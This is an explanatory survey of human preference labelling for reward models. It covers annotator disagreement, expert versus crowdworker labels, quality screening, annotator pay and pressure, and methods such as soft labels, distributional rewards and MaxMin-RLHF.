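Time pressure explains some of this. The passages were about 5,000 tokens long, very roughly 3,750 words. At the reading speeds de Langis and colleagues measured, reading one would take about 20 minutes, and people had three minutes. But the students had ten minutes and could run the programs, and they still approved many that didn't work.

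The programming results also show how annotators can agree for the wrong reasons. The students' judgements correlated at 0.49 with whether a program was correct. If their mistakes had been independent, their judgements would have correlated with one another at only about 0.24 (0.49²), but the actual correlation was 0.63. Students typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so they probably overlooked the same unusual inputs.

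Newer studies have found similar problems in ordinary use. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* fact-checked a sample of 50 conversations. Only 12 responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. By contrast, a user who knew a lot about Italian comics kept testing the model until it made something up. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. The samples are small, but the results fit the ibuprofen example, where the detail that impresses a layperson has no bearing on whether the answer is true.

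### How often specialists agree

Specialists often disagree too. For HealthBench (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of answers to health questions, physicians judged whether a response met a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Most cases had two judges, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

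Physicians agreed on more than three quarters of cases, but they answered "met" 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement on about 65%. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.36, in the same range as the unfiltered figures for crowdworkers and students choosing between responses. Borgohain and Mariathas also quote a range of 55% to 75% from the HealthBench paper. That range is probably lower because the underlying score weights "met" and "not met" equally, although "not met" was much rarer.

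Borgohain and Mariathas then attributed 2.4% of the variation in the labels to the physician, 15.8% to the criterion and 81.8% to everything else. A few very strict or lenient physicians therefore caused little of the disagreement, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual ones lowered it by only 0.06 percentage points. Because the statistical model has no term for the response, the 81.8% includes real differences between responses that meet a criterion and responses that don't, although the paper treats it as noise in how physicians judge particular cases. Since two physicians disagree about 22% of the time, disagreement makes up roughly 60% of the total variation.

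Physicians who seemed to be working within their own specialty agreed no more than others. This is weak evidence, because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they judged. Missing context and ambiguous wording made a clearer difference. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where a separate panel had found either problem, compared with 13.4% where the only uncertainty was medical and 13.2% where there was none. The three groups of cases may have involved different criteria, which could explain part of the gap.

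Mental health specialists sometimes agree even less. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses after a long session to align their standards. Their intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from the responses rather than the raters, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The paper attributes the low agreement to "principled disagreement" between clinical approaches. That may be right, but each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study can't show that they would have given the same ratings a week later.

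Narrower questions can help annotators agree. Two clinical experts in *What Users Cannot See* (2026) rated 60 responses that offered emotional support. Their kappa was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing, though the 95% interval for endorsing is wide, from 0.04 to 0.64.

Research on medical diagnosis suggests that experts disagree partly because each expert's own judgment varies when they see the same case again. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists agreed on 48% of borderline breast biopsies, and another in which pathologists who saw a borderline biopsy twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. If the two figures are comparable, lasting differences between pathologists explain little of their disagreement on such cases.

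### Experts and crowdworkers on the same comparisons

Jha looked at the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons (27.6%) on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. This avoids having to pick a winner for a group whose annotators disagree. Crowdworkers and experts gave different labels on 23.6% of these comparisons and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Across all 10,461 comparisons, the share with opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for resolving disagreements within a group.

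Jha does not compare these figures with results from two samples of the same pool, so they do not show whether the differences come from expertise or chance. Suppose every crowdworker and expert had the same chances on every comparison: two-thirds of choosing the better response, one-sixth of calling a tie and one-sixth of choosing the worse response. Two experts would then disagree half the time, as Jha found. On 25% of comparisons, the two experts would agree with each other and so would two crowdworkers. In those cases, the experts' label would differ from the crowdworkers' 20% of the time, and the two pairs would choose opposite winners 10% of the time.

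These figures are close to the real ones, even though the example assumes that expertise has no effect. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, which would lower the 10%, so some of the 9.2% may reflect a genuine difference between the pools. MultiPref could help show whether the pools differ. They do if an expert and a crowdworker disagree more often than two people from the same pool do on average.

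Data from MT-Bench, a test of chat models, give another reason for doubt. The benchmark's own authors and a group of recruited experts chose opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 comparisons. That rate is almost the same as in MultiPref, even though neither group consisted of ordinary crowdworkers.

Jha also ranked six models using each pool's labels, and the ranking did not change. But changing pools shifted win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points, so models with similar win rates could easily have changed places. The two closest models were 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping. When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed rank in 28% of the resamples.

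If ten models covered the same range of win rates, the gaps between neighbours would shrink to 2.2 points, and each neighbouring pair would have about a 20% chance of swapping. With nine pairs, the chance of at least one swap is about 1 − 0.8⁹, or 0.87. Jha's more exact figure is 0.86 for ten models and almost 1 for 20. These figures assume that the pool affects each model independently. A single swap between neighbours would matter little to someone choosing a model.

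The changes in win rates are better evidence of a real difference between the pools than the 9.2% figure is. With about 3,500 comparisons per model, random variation in individual labels would typically move a win rate by at most 1.2 points, but the typical change was 1.9 points. Expertise need not be the cause, since a few annotators with strong preferences who labeled many comparisons could shift a pool's results.

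Studies also define "expert" differently. MultiPref's experts had a relevant graduate degree. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) used the term for well-educated in-house annotators who had completed several rounds of training. On 209 comparisons, these annotators gave the same label as annotators hired from the general public 70% of the time and the opposite label 4.5% of the time. That study doesn't compare annotators within the same group either.

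The two studies also differ on which group language models resemble. When Jha had three open models judge MultiPref comparisons, they agreed with the crowdworkers 3.7 to 6.9 points more often than with the experts. Yan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with their two groups on 85 examples, chosen mainly because the groups disagreed, and it matched the trained annotators 64% of the time and the outside annotators 44%. That study's prompts included mathematics and logic, where careful annotators and a capable model could both find the right answer. An AI judge's reported agreement with people therefore depends partly on which people provided the labels.

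### One standard or many views

Whether disagreement is a problem depends on what annotators have to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes two designs. A prescriptive design gives annotators one standard to apply regardless of their own opinions, while a descriptive design asks for their personal views.

To show the difference, the researchers had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

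| What annotators received | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally found the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The third group agreed no more than the first, and the two groups tended to disagree about the same posts. Mentioning criteria was evidently not enough, and without detailed guidelines people relied on their own views.

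Under a prescriptive design, disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear or incomplete, so the developer should correct the label or rewrite the guidelines. Under a descriptive design, people may disagree because they hold different beliefs, although some labels will still be mistakes. Low agreement then shows that people are divided on a subject, and a majority vote discards the differences in belief that the developer wanted to learn about.

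For example, guidelines might tell annotators to prefer sympathy over advice when a user has failed a driving test. Annotators would then agree on the sympathetic response, but their labels would not show what people who fail driving tests want. That is fine if the developer has good reason to want a sympathetic model. Röttger and colleagues do not favour either design in general, but they object to datasets that follow neither, because the labels in those datasets don't consistently apply one standard or record a clear range of views.

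HelpSteer2-Preference's guidelines ranked the qualities to consider, but annotators had to decide for themselves what a clear response looks like. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't record which guideline they relied on, and proposes collecting this information with each label. A developer could then see whether two annotators who disagreed had used different guidelines or applied the same one differently.

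More precise rules can also produce agreement on the wrong thing. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), researchers clarified the instructions for language models that judged responses. On a set of summaries, the models then agreed more with one another but not detectably more with people. Rewriting the clauses that the models had disagreed about raised their agreement with one another the most. Agreement with people was slightly higher when the researchers rewrote other clauses, but that difference could be due to chance. Human annotators might also respond to clearer instructions differently than models do.

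### What each quality check removes

A quality check that removes errors from one task can remove opinions from another. Kraus and Kroll distinguish three kinds of task. The first has an observable answer, such as the number of words in a response. The second requires annotators to recognise a pattern that guidelines can describe, with some reasonable disagreement about borderline cases. The third requires them to draw on their own experience and beliefs. A preference label often combines all three, because one response may be over the word limit, badly organised and funny.

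For its InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI chose contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers on test material. This kind of screening can favour shared taste over care. Suppose one applicant shares the researchers' tastes but makes a mistake on 10% of comparisons, while another makes no mistakes but prefers shorter answers and so disagrees with the researchers on 30%. A cut-off at 75% agreement keeps the careless applicant and rejects the careful one. If every comparison had a factually correct winner, the same test would measure knowledge. The screened contractors also agreed with one another slightly less often than an unscreened comparison group did.

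Training sessions can correct misunderstandings before they affect thousands of labels. Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds with feedback, small pilot studies and tasks short enough not to tire people out. They also warn against defining vague concepts too rigidly. Correcting an annotator who misread "concise" as "incomplete" will make later labels more accurate, but correcting one who preferred a religious reply to a grieving user may teach that person to hide a preference that some users share.

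**Test items** are comparisons with known answers, which the developer mixes into annotators' ordinary work. They work well when annotators can check the answer, as with arithmetic or a quotation. When the "known" answer is only the most popular choice, careful annotators with unusual tastes will fail them.

**Attention checks** test only whether annotators are reading, for example by instructing them to choose the second response. They are the least likely of these checks to remove a minority view. But a layperson can pass them by reading carefully and still believe a false claim about ibuprofen.

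**Removing disputed labels** comes last, and it can hide a lot of disagreement. The HelpSteer2-Preference filter, for example, keeps only the three closest labels. Suppose a question divides the public evenly, with half the people answering −2 and half answering 2. If three people judge it, they will all agree a quarter of the time, and otherwise the filter will drop the question. If five people judge it, at least three must give the same answer, so the three closest labels will be identical and the finished dataset will show a unanimous preference.

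The filter works well when the two labels it discards are mistakes, but when they reflect differences of opinion, adding annotators makes the problem worse. NVIDIA also removed annotators who often disagreed with others, which has the same weakness as screening by agreement.

### Pay, time and AI-written labels

Annotators need time to read before they can use their knowledge. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour, and about 69% had to meet average times per task. Over half of those said the times were often too short to do the work accurately. One worker described having five minutes to read, grade and comment on an essay-length text.

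According to the union's summary, 87% were regularly given tasks for which they lacked adequate training, including people for whom this happened about once a month. For 46%, it happened several times a week or more. Only 14% found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, and 31% had been suspended. A worker with a business background said that someone without that expertise had marked down their work, and that managers had discouraged an appeal. Such a system gives annotators a reason to guess what a reviewer will accept.

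The union campaigns for these workers, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Many respondents also did other kinds of work, such as rating search results. The survey is therefore better evidence of how rushed labelling happens than of how many preference labels it affects.

Annotators can also save time by letting a chat model do the work. In September 2026, the technology publication 404 Media reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). Eight days earlier, Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, had reported that OpenAI had hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations and rating the responses, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic.

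The second story draws on internal documents and anonymous interviews. Two of three contractors on OpenAI projects said that people had been dismissed for using AI, and one of the three described it as common. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter. Mercor, a company that had hired two of the contractors, said that it bans the practice and immediately removes anyone it catches. Cox does not say how many labels came from AI.

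According to one document, reviewers must not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. Instead, they look for signs such as repeated words, typical AI punctuation and very fast work. These signs could help identify a critique written by a chatbot. They are less useful when an annotator copies only the chatbot's choice between two responses, because there is no writing to examine.

Agreement rates would not help much either in detecting annotators who secretly copy a chat model. Suppose annotators agree 65% of the time, both with one another and with a popular model. If one in five copies that model, overall agreement rises to only 66%. If half of them do, it rises to 74%, which a developer might welcome as an improvement. The copied labels would also include the model's faults, such as sensitivity to the order of the responses. The three models Jha tested reversed their choice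 on 24% to 45% of comparisons when the two responses swapped places.

Some annotators don't try to choose well. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response. If annotators can identify the better response 80% of the time, but 5% of them deliberately choose the one they think is worse, the better response is chosen 77% of the time. A few such people do limited damage to a large dataset, but one of them could decide the label on any comparison that only one person judges.

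### Sending hard comparisons to experts

Experts are expensive, so a developer may want to send them only the comparisons that need them. Communications Workers of America says that Google used to encourage its raters to pass specialised material to someone with more knowledge, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who understood only the style of the two ibuprofen responses might choose the incorrect one because its explanation was clear.

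It is hard to tell in advance which comparisons need an expert. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which HealthBench cases would divide physicians. Using features such as response length, they ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A method that represented the full text as numbers did no better than guessing. The similarity of the models was no guide either in MultiPref, where experts and crowdworkers gave different majority labels on 48.1% of comparisons between the most closely matched models and 51.4% between the least closely matched.

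A developer could instead collect ordinary labels first and send the disputed comparisons to experts. This would catch errors that some annotators notice, but not errors that most of them share. If each annotator has a 65% chance of approving a wrong answer, as in one of the tests by Wen and colleagues, three annotators will all approve it 27% of the time, and it will not go to an expert. At least two of the three will approve it 72% of the time, so a majority vote would approve the wrong answer more often than a single annotator would. Sending experts a random sample of undisputed comparisons as well would show how often annotators agree on a wrong answer.

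One expert may not be enough. In *Distinct Profiles*, a single counselling expert's ratings had a reliability of only 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the five qualities. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average over several experts:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In this formula, k is the number of experts and r is the reliability of one expert's ratings. The average of three experts' ratings would have a reliability of 0.43 to 0.51, and the average of nine would have 0.69 to 0.76. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* reports 0.79 to 0.84 for averaged ratings. By the formula, that would take about 15 experts, but only 8 to 10 rated each session. Averaging is useful when experts differ by chance. If they differ because they follow different schools of therapy, the average may be a compromise that none of them would recommend.

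Routing comparisons to experts works best when the better response depends on a fact that an expert knows or has time to check, as with ibuprofen. It helps less with a choice between a funny reply and a formal one, because an expert's taste has no special authority there. Experts also can't supply information that the user left out. HealthBench physicians disagreed on 35.3% of cases that another panel had marked as lacking context, compared with 25.8% of cases with enough context. When context is missing, the developer would probably learn more by asking the user for it than by hiring another physician.

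## What a reward model learns from divided labels

Annotators may disagree because a request is vague, their tastes differ or someone made a mistake, but a reward model is usually trained only on their choices. Suppose 60% of annotators choose response A nine times in ten, and the other 40% choose response B nine times in ten. A then wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58% of the labels, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of ln(0.58 / 0.42), about 0.32. The gap would be the same if every annotator chose A 58% of the time.

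One label per comparison cannot distinguish these two populations, and neither can labels from more people, because each new person has a 58% chance of choosing A in either population. Asking each person to label the same pair twice would distinguish them, because people in the divided population repeat their choice 82% of the time, compared with 51% in the mildly inclined one.

Comparing responses two at a time can hide a division completely. If half of all annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50/50, just as it would if nobody had a preference. Asking people to rank all three at once would reveal the division, because nobody would put B first. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) criticises the usual reliance on binary comparisons and argues that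 three-way preferences are necessary.

The distinction matters because the two populations need different chat models. If everyone mildly prefers A, the best a developer can do is give everyone A. In the divided population, a chat model that had each user's group as input could match people's choices 90% of the time, instead of 58%.

Reinforcement learning then magnifies the small gap. With the standard penalty for drifting from the starting model, ideal training multiplies the original odds of A over B by exp(gap / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model is equally likely to give either response and β is 0.1, a gap of 0.32 multiplies the odds by about 25. The trained model then gives A 96% of the time, although 40% of people strongly favour B.

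Random errors do much less harm. Suppose everyone would choose A 90% of the time, but annotators click the wrong button one time in five. A's share falls to 74% and the reward gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05, but A still wins, and more labels make that result more certain. In the divided population, a million labels would estimate the 58% very precisely but wouldn't show that 40% of people want something else.

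### Why a compromise can beat the majority's favourite

With more than two responses, a reward model can rank one response above another that most annotators prefer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied training with hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but is missing from the training data, such as who the annotator is. They proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained this way ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of being preferred to the others.

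Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels ranks B first, although most people prefer A to B. The best fit makes each response's predicted total of wins equal its actual total, and B has the most wins, so it gets the highest reward. The rewards are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. With these rewards, the model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

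A beats every other response head-to-head. Borda count can pass over such a response, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists among the method's known failures. But B is a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% rank A last. A more awkward problem is that including C changes the winner. Nobody ranks C first, yet if the developer had left it out, A would have won by 60% to 40%. A developer's choice of which responses to compare can therefore determine which group gets its way.

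Borda count also rewards strategic voting. If just over a third of A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall below A's and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way. A paid annotator who judges isolated pairs probably has little reason to do this, and would need to guess how others were voting. An organised group of users rating a public chatbot has a stronger motive.

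The proof assumes unlimited labels, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any response any score. Real reward models must generalise from limited examples. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also cites Dai and Fleisig's point that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chat model has a vast range of possible responses and changes as developers collect data. Borda count therefore describes how reward models tend to combine opinions better than it predicts the exact ranking one will produce.

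### What votes leave out about strength of feeling

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose this majority is 80% of users, and each of them loses 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, while each of the other 20% gains 10. Mentioning the grant brings an average benefit of 1.2 points, but 80% of users vote against it, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to responses that leave it out.

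If low-income students gained only 3 points each, the average would be −0.2 and leaving the grant out would be better, but every annotator would vote the same way as before. The developer therefore cannot tell from the labels which situation applies. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also prove that the learned order is correct when hidden context acts like random noise of the same kind on every response. Accidental clicks may fit that description, but the grant does not, because it matters a great deal to a few people and very little to the rest.

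Maximizing average benefit isn't always better than counting votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". A small group that liked a hateful response strongly enough could outweigh everyone who mildly objected to it.

### How reward models score disputed comparisons

Zhang and colleagues, who traced the causes of diverging preferences, also tested how reward models handle them. They trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on 500 new comparisons from each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. One of these models learned to predict the annotators' combined helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2 directly. The table shows the average gap between the scores it predicted for the two responses.

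| What the annotators thought | Average gap in predicted score |
|---|---|
| They agreed on a winner | 1.57 |
| They disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| They disagreed, including milder cases | 1.22 |
| They agreed on a tie | 0.86 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward models are about as decisive on disputed comparisons as on agreed ones. This slightly overstates the similarity, because in these figures the gaps for disputed comparisons lie between half and two thirds of the way from agreed ties to agreed winners. Some decisiveness is also correct, since a good reward model should favour the majority's choice when four annotators split three to one.

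The stronger finding is that the size of the gap between a reward model's scores for two responses doesn't show whether annotators disagreed. The researchers measured how often a strongly disputed comparison had a smaller gap than an agreed one. This measure is called AUROC, and guessing would score 0.5. Bradley–Terry models trained on combined labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. Two much larger published reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref.

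On MultiPref, a language model acting as judge picked a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (73.8% of comparisons) as when they agreed (73.1%). On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often when they disagreed (57.3% compared with 64.6%).

### Soft labels

The simplest way to keep some of the disagreement is to train on the share of annotators who chose each response. The developer collects several labels for a comparison, calculates the share s who chose A, and trains the reward model to make its predicted probability p match that share. The quantity to minimise is

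loss = −[s × ln(p) + (1 − s) × ln(1 − p)]

which is lowest when p equals s. If three of five annotators choose A, a majority vote sets s to 1, and training keeps trying to widen the gap. A soft label sets s to 0.6, so the ideal gap is only ln(0.6 / 0.4), about 0.41. Entering the five labels as five separate training examples has the same effect on that comparison.

Zhang and colleagues in effect tested this by also training on every individual label. On MultiPref comparisons with an agreed winner, the Bradley–Terry model's average confidence in its choice fell from 79% to 67%. But the model matched annotators' choices slightly less often (64.8%, down from 66.3%) and was no better at identifying comparisons that annotators disputed, with an AUROC of 0.44. Soft labels can correct overconfidence, but a single reward gap still cannot distinguish a 58/42 split caused by divided people from one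 caused by mild preferences.

Soft labels also cost more, because at three labels per comparison, the same budget covers only a third as many comparisons. Three labels also give only a rough estimate of how opinion divides, since three annotators drawn from a population split 58/42 will be unanimous 27% of the time.

Chat models can also learn directly from the share of people who choose each answer. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on these shares from surveys of Americans. On new questions, the average distance between the model's distribution of answers and people's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Making the original model less confident by a fixed amount reduced the distance to 0.17, so part of the gain required no information about people's views on particular questions.

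The trained model did worse on most of the general-knowledge topics shown. A second version, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, did better on general knowledge, but it often broke off stories early and told jokes without a punchline. Those answers are only a few words long, so the model may have learned to be brief from their format, not from the soft labels. Jo did not train a comparison model on single winning answers, which could have shown whether the format or the soft labels were responsible.

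### Did keeping every rating make models less toxic?

Ali and colleagues also used the ratings from their study of group differences to compare ways of handling disagreement. They fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with DPO, then had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of their new responses from 0 to 1. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, about 53% more than the 0.158 reduction from majority vote.

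| How the researchers combined ratings | Change in toxicity | Labels for training |
|---|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 | About 3.1 per response |
| Averaged and rounded | −0.229 | One per response |
| Took the majority vote | −0.158 | One per response |
| Kept one participant's rating | −0.146 | One per response |
| Kept only unanimous ratings | −0.039 | One each for about 15% of responses |

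Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal and that majority vote suppresses it. But majority vote also reduced the training data, from about 5,475 ratings to 1,761 labels. They report using equal-sized datasets to compare social groups and training methods, but not for the comparison involving majority vote.

Keeping only one participant's rating provides a rough check, because it uses as many labels as majority vote without combining participants' views. It reduced toxicity slightly less than majority vote did, so uncombined ratings had no advantage when the number of labels was equal.

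The amount of data can't be the whole explanation either, because averaging also left one label per response and did almost as well as keeping every rating. Majority vote works poorly when about three people choose among five answers. If they answer 1, 2 and 4, there is no majority, and the researchers' rule picks one of the answers at random. Averaging uses all three and gives about 2, which would make the label more accurate even if all the disagreement were random error. But averaging also hides real division, because a 1 and a 5 become a 3. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using all the ratings, though it only weakly suggests that the models benefited from information about disagreement.

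The five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for a three-point scale and 0.198 for a binary one, so its reduction was about 22% larger than the binary scale's. Participants answered only on the five-point scale, and the researchers merged answers to create the other two. For the binary version they also dropped neutral ratings, which again left less data. The 22% difference therefore reflects the effect of simplifying existing ratings. People who had only two options from the start might have used them differently.

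### Distributional rewards

A distributional reward model predicts a range of rewards for each response instead of a single number. In one version, the model outputs a mean and a spread. To compare responses A and B, it subtracts B's distribution from A's, and the portion of the result above zero is the predicted share of people who prefer A.

Even win-or-lose labels can reveal a wide spread in how people value a kind of response, if it appears in enough comparisons. A response that half of people love and half hate wins about half its comparisons, whether the other response is good or bad, and no single score produces that pattern. Siththaranjan and colleagues built an artificial test with responses of this kind, and their method correctly assigned those responses a wide spread of scores.

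Zhang and colleagues also used the strength of each preference. They counted a reward difference between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything larger as a significant preference for A, with the same cut-offs for B. They then trained the model so that its predicted share of each answer matched the annotators' actual answers. If two pairs of responses both have an average difference of 0.3 in A's favour, but opinions vary much more about one pair, the model should predict more significant preferences for that pair, both for A and for B.

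| Label | Standard deviation of 2 | Standard deviation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 27% | 1% |
| A slightly better | 19% | 34% |
| Tie | 20% | 60% |
| B slightly better | 16% | 5% |
| B significantly better | 18% | 0% |

Labels with five possible answers can therefore separate strong division from mild preference, which a plain choice between A and B cannot do.

This model reached an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref, about 0.16 above the Bradley–Terry model trained on combined labels, and chose the preferred response just as accurately. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted how many people would give each helpfulness score did best, with an AUROC of 0.648, also about 0.16 above the Bradley–Terry models. The method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, which uses only the winner of each comparison, detected disputes better than guessing but chose the preferred response only 53%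 of the time on MultiPref.

An AUROC of 0.65 is still low. Suppose 15 of 100 comparisons are strongly disputed, people agree on the rest, and a developer flags the 15 that the model rates as most divided. Very roughly, four of those would be real disputes, compared with two if the developer flagged at random. A developer can use a distributional model to find likely disputes, but it is not accurate enough to remove them automatically.

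Zhang and colleagues ranked the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests, by predicted divisiveness and read the top 50. In 21 of them, the dispute was about whether to comply or refuse, and in eight it was about an underspecified request.

A developer can also use the spread to avoid risky responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's public dataset, in which annotators judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The reward model's input did not include the criterion, so the criterion was hidden context. The researchers then used prompts designed to trick chat models into harmful behaviour and counted how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one.

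| Reward model and training labels | Favoured the harmful response | Picked the more helpful response on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both together, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both together, using the bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

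In the last row, the distributional model scores each response near the lowest reward it might deserve. With this cautious rule, it favoured harmful responses about half as often as the ordinary model did, but its accuracy on helpfulness fell by two points. Without the rule, the distributional model was no safer than the ordinary one.

The researchers tested only reward models, not a chat model trained with them. A chat model that learned from worst-case scores might avoid anything divisive, including a good joke or a frank answer about religion. In this dataset, the developer could simply record which question each annotator had answered. Distributional rewards are more useful when nobody knows the hidden context.

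### Training for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, gives each group of annotators its own reward model. It works as follows:

1. The developer decides how many groups to look for and starts with that many reward models.
2. Software assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's labels.
3. Each reward model trains on its own annotators' labels. The software then reassigns the annotators and repeats the process until the groups settle.
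4. The chat model generates responses, and every reward model scores them.
5. Training improves the chat model for the group with the lowest average reward, then checks again which group is worst off.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested how well an ordinary reward model predicts a minority's choices. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted the first group's choices with 67% accuracy and the second's with 70%. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72% for the first group and 42% for the second, which is worse than guessing.

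A developer could easily miss this, because those accuracies would average about 69% on test labels with the same ten-to-one mix, which is almost the same as the overall accuracy when the groups are equal in size.

The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the original model. In three pairs of simulated groups, the MaxMin model won 55% to 60% of comparisons when GPT-4 judged as a member of the second group. Models trained with one reward model on ten-to-one data won 45% to 46%. By this measure, the larger group did no worse with the MaxMin model.

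Each test used only 50 prompts, so a single win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points. The paper describes the users behind the MaxMin reward models as evenly split between the two groups, so ordinary training on evenly split data is the fairer comparison. Its win rate for the second group was 52% to 54%, which leaves MaxMin a much smaller advantage.

These tests were also favourable in other ways. The simulated users fell into exactly two groups, the researchers set the software to find two, and by the fourth round it had sorted every user correctly. Real annotators may not form neat groups, and software can sort them only if each label is linked to the person who gave it and each person has given many labels. In the smaller experiment with film reviews, a short, positive review could satisfy both groups, so their preferences barely conflicted.

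When groups' wishes conflict, protecting the worst-off group can mean that fewer people get what they want. Suppose 95% of people want response A, 5% want response B, each side gains equally from getting its choice, and no compromise exists. A chat model trained to follow this rule gives each response half the time, because any other mix would leave one group worse off. Half of all users then get what they want, compared with 95% if the model always gives A. The split would still be even if the minority were 1%.

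Comparing groups also requires a common scale, which Bradley–Terry rewards don't provide. If one group's rewards were all 100 points higher, that group would never appear worst off. A developer could instead measure how much each group gains over the original chat model. Even then, a group with consistent labels would have larger reward gaps than one that makes more random errors.

*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the groups' preferences as competing goals and looks for models that cannot be improved for one group without making another worse off. This avoids giving the worst-off group absolute priority, but it often leaves several models to choose from. In the conflict between A and B, every mix from always A to always B meets the standard. Personalised methods avoid choosing one model for everyone. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Personalizing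 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that ordinary RLHF averages over people's differences and serves subgroups poorly. In PRISM-X, however, personalised tuning brought only a small extra gain.

### People who accept more than one response

Preference labels also don't show whether the 40% of annotators who prefer B would accept A or find it useless. A chat model that always gives A does far more harm in the second case.

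In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked twenty Malaysian participants directly whether each of three model responses to each prompt was acceptable. The prompts covered topics on which Malaysians often differ, such as religion, language and work. One example is the date of Malaysia's independence. "1957" is right for the Federation of Malaya, while "1963" refers to the formation of Malaysia, which also included Sabah and Sarawak.

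Three people judged three responses to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, a majority found at least two of the responses acceptable. Individual participants accepted more than one response 70% of the time. When the researchers chose the response with the most support for each prompt, the first response won 57 times, against 36 and 14 for the other two. Yet majorities accepted the three responses about equally often (on 79, 80 and 73 prompts). Two or more responses tied for the most support on 44 prompts, so much of the first response's lead may come from how the researchers broke ties.

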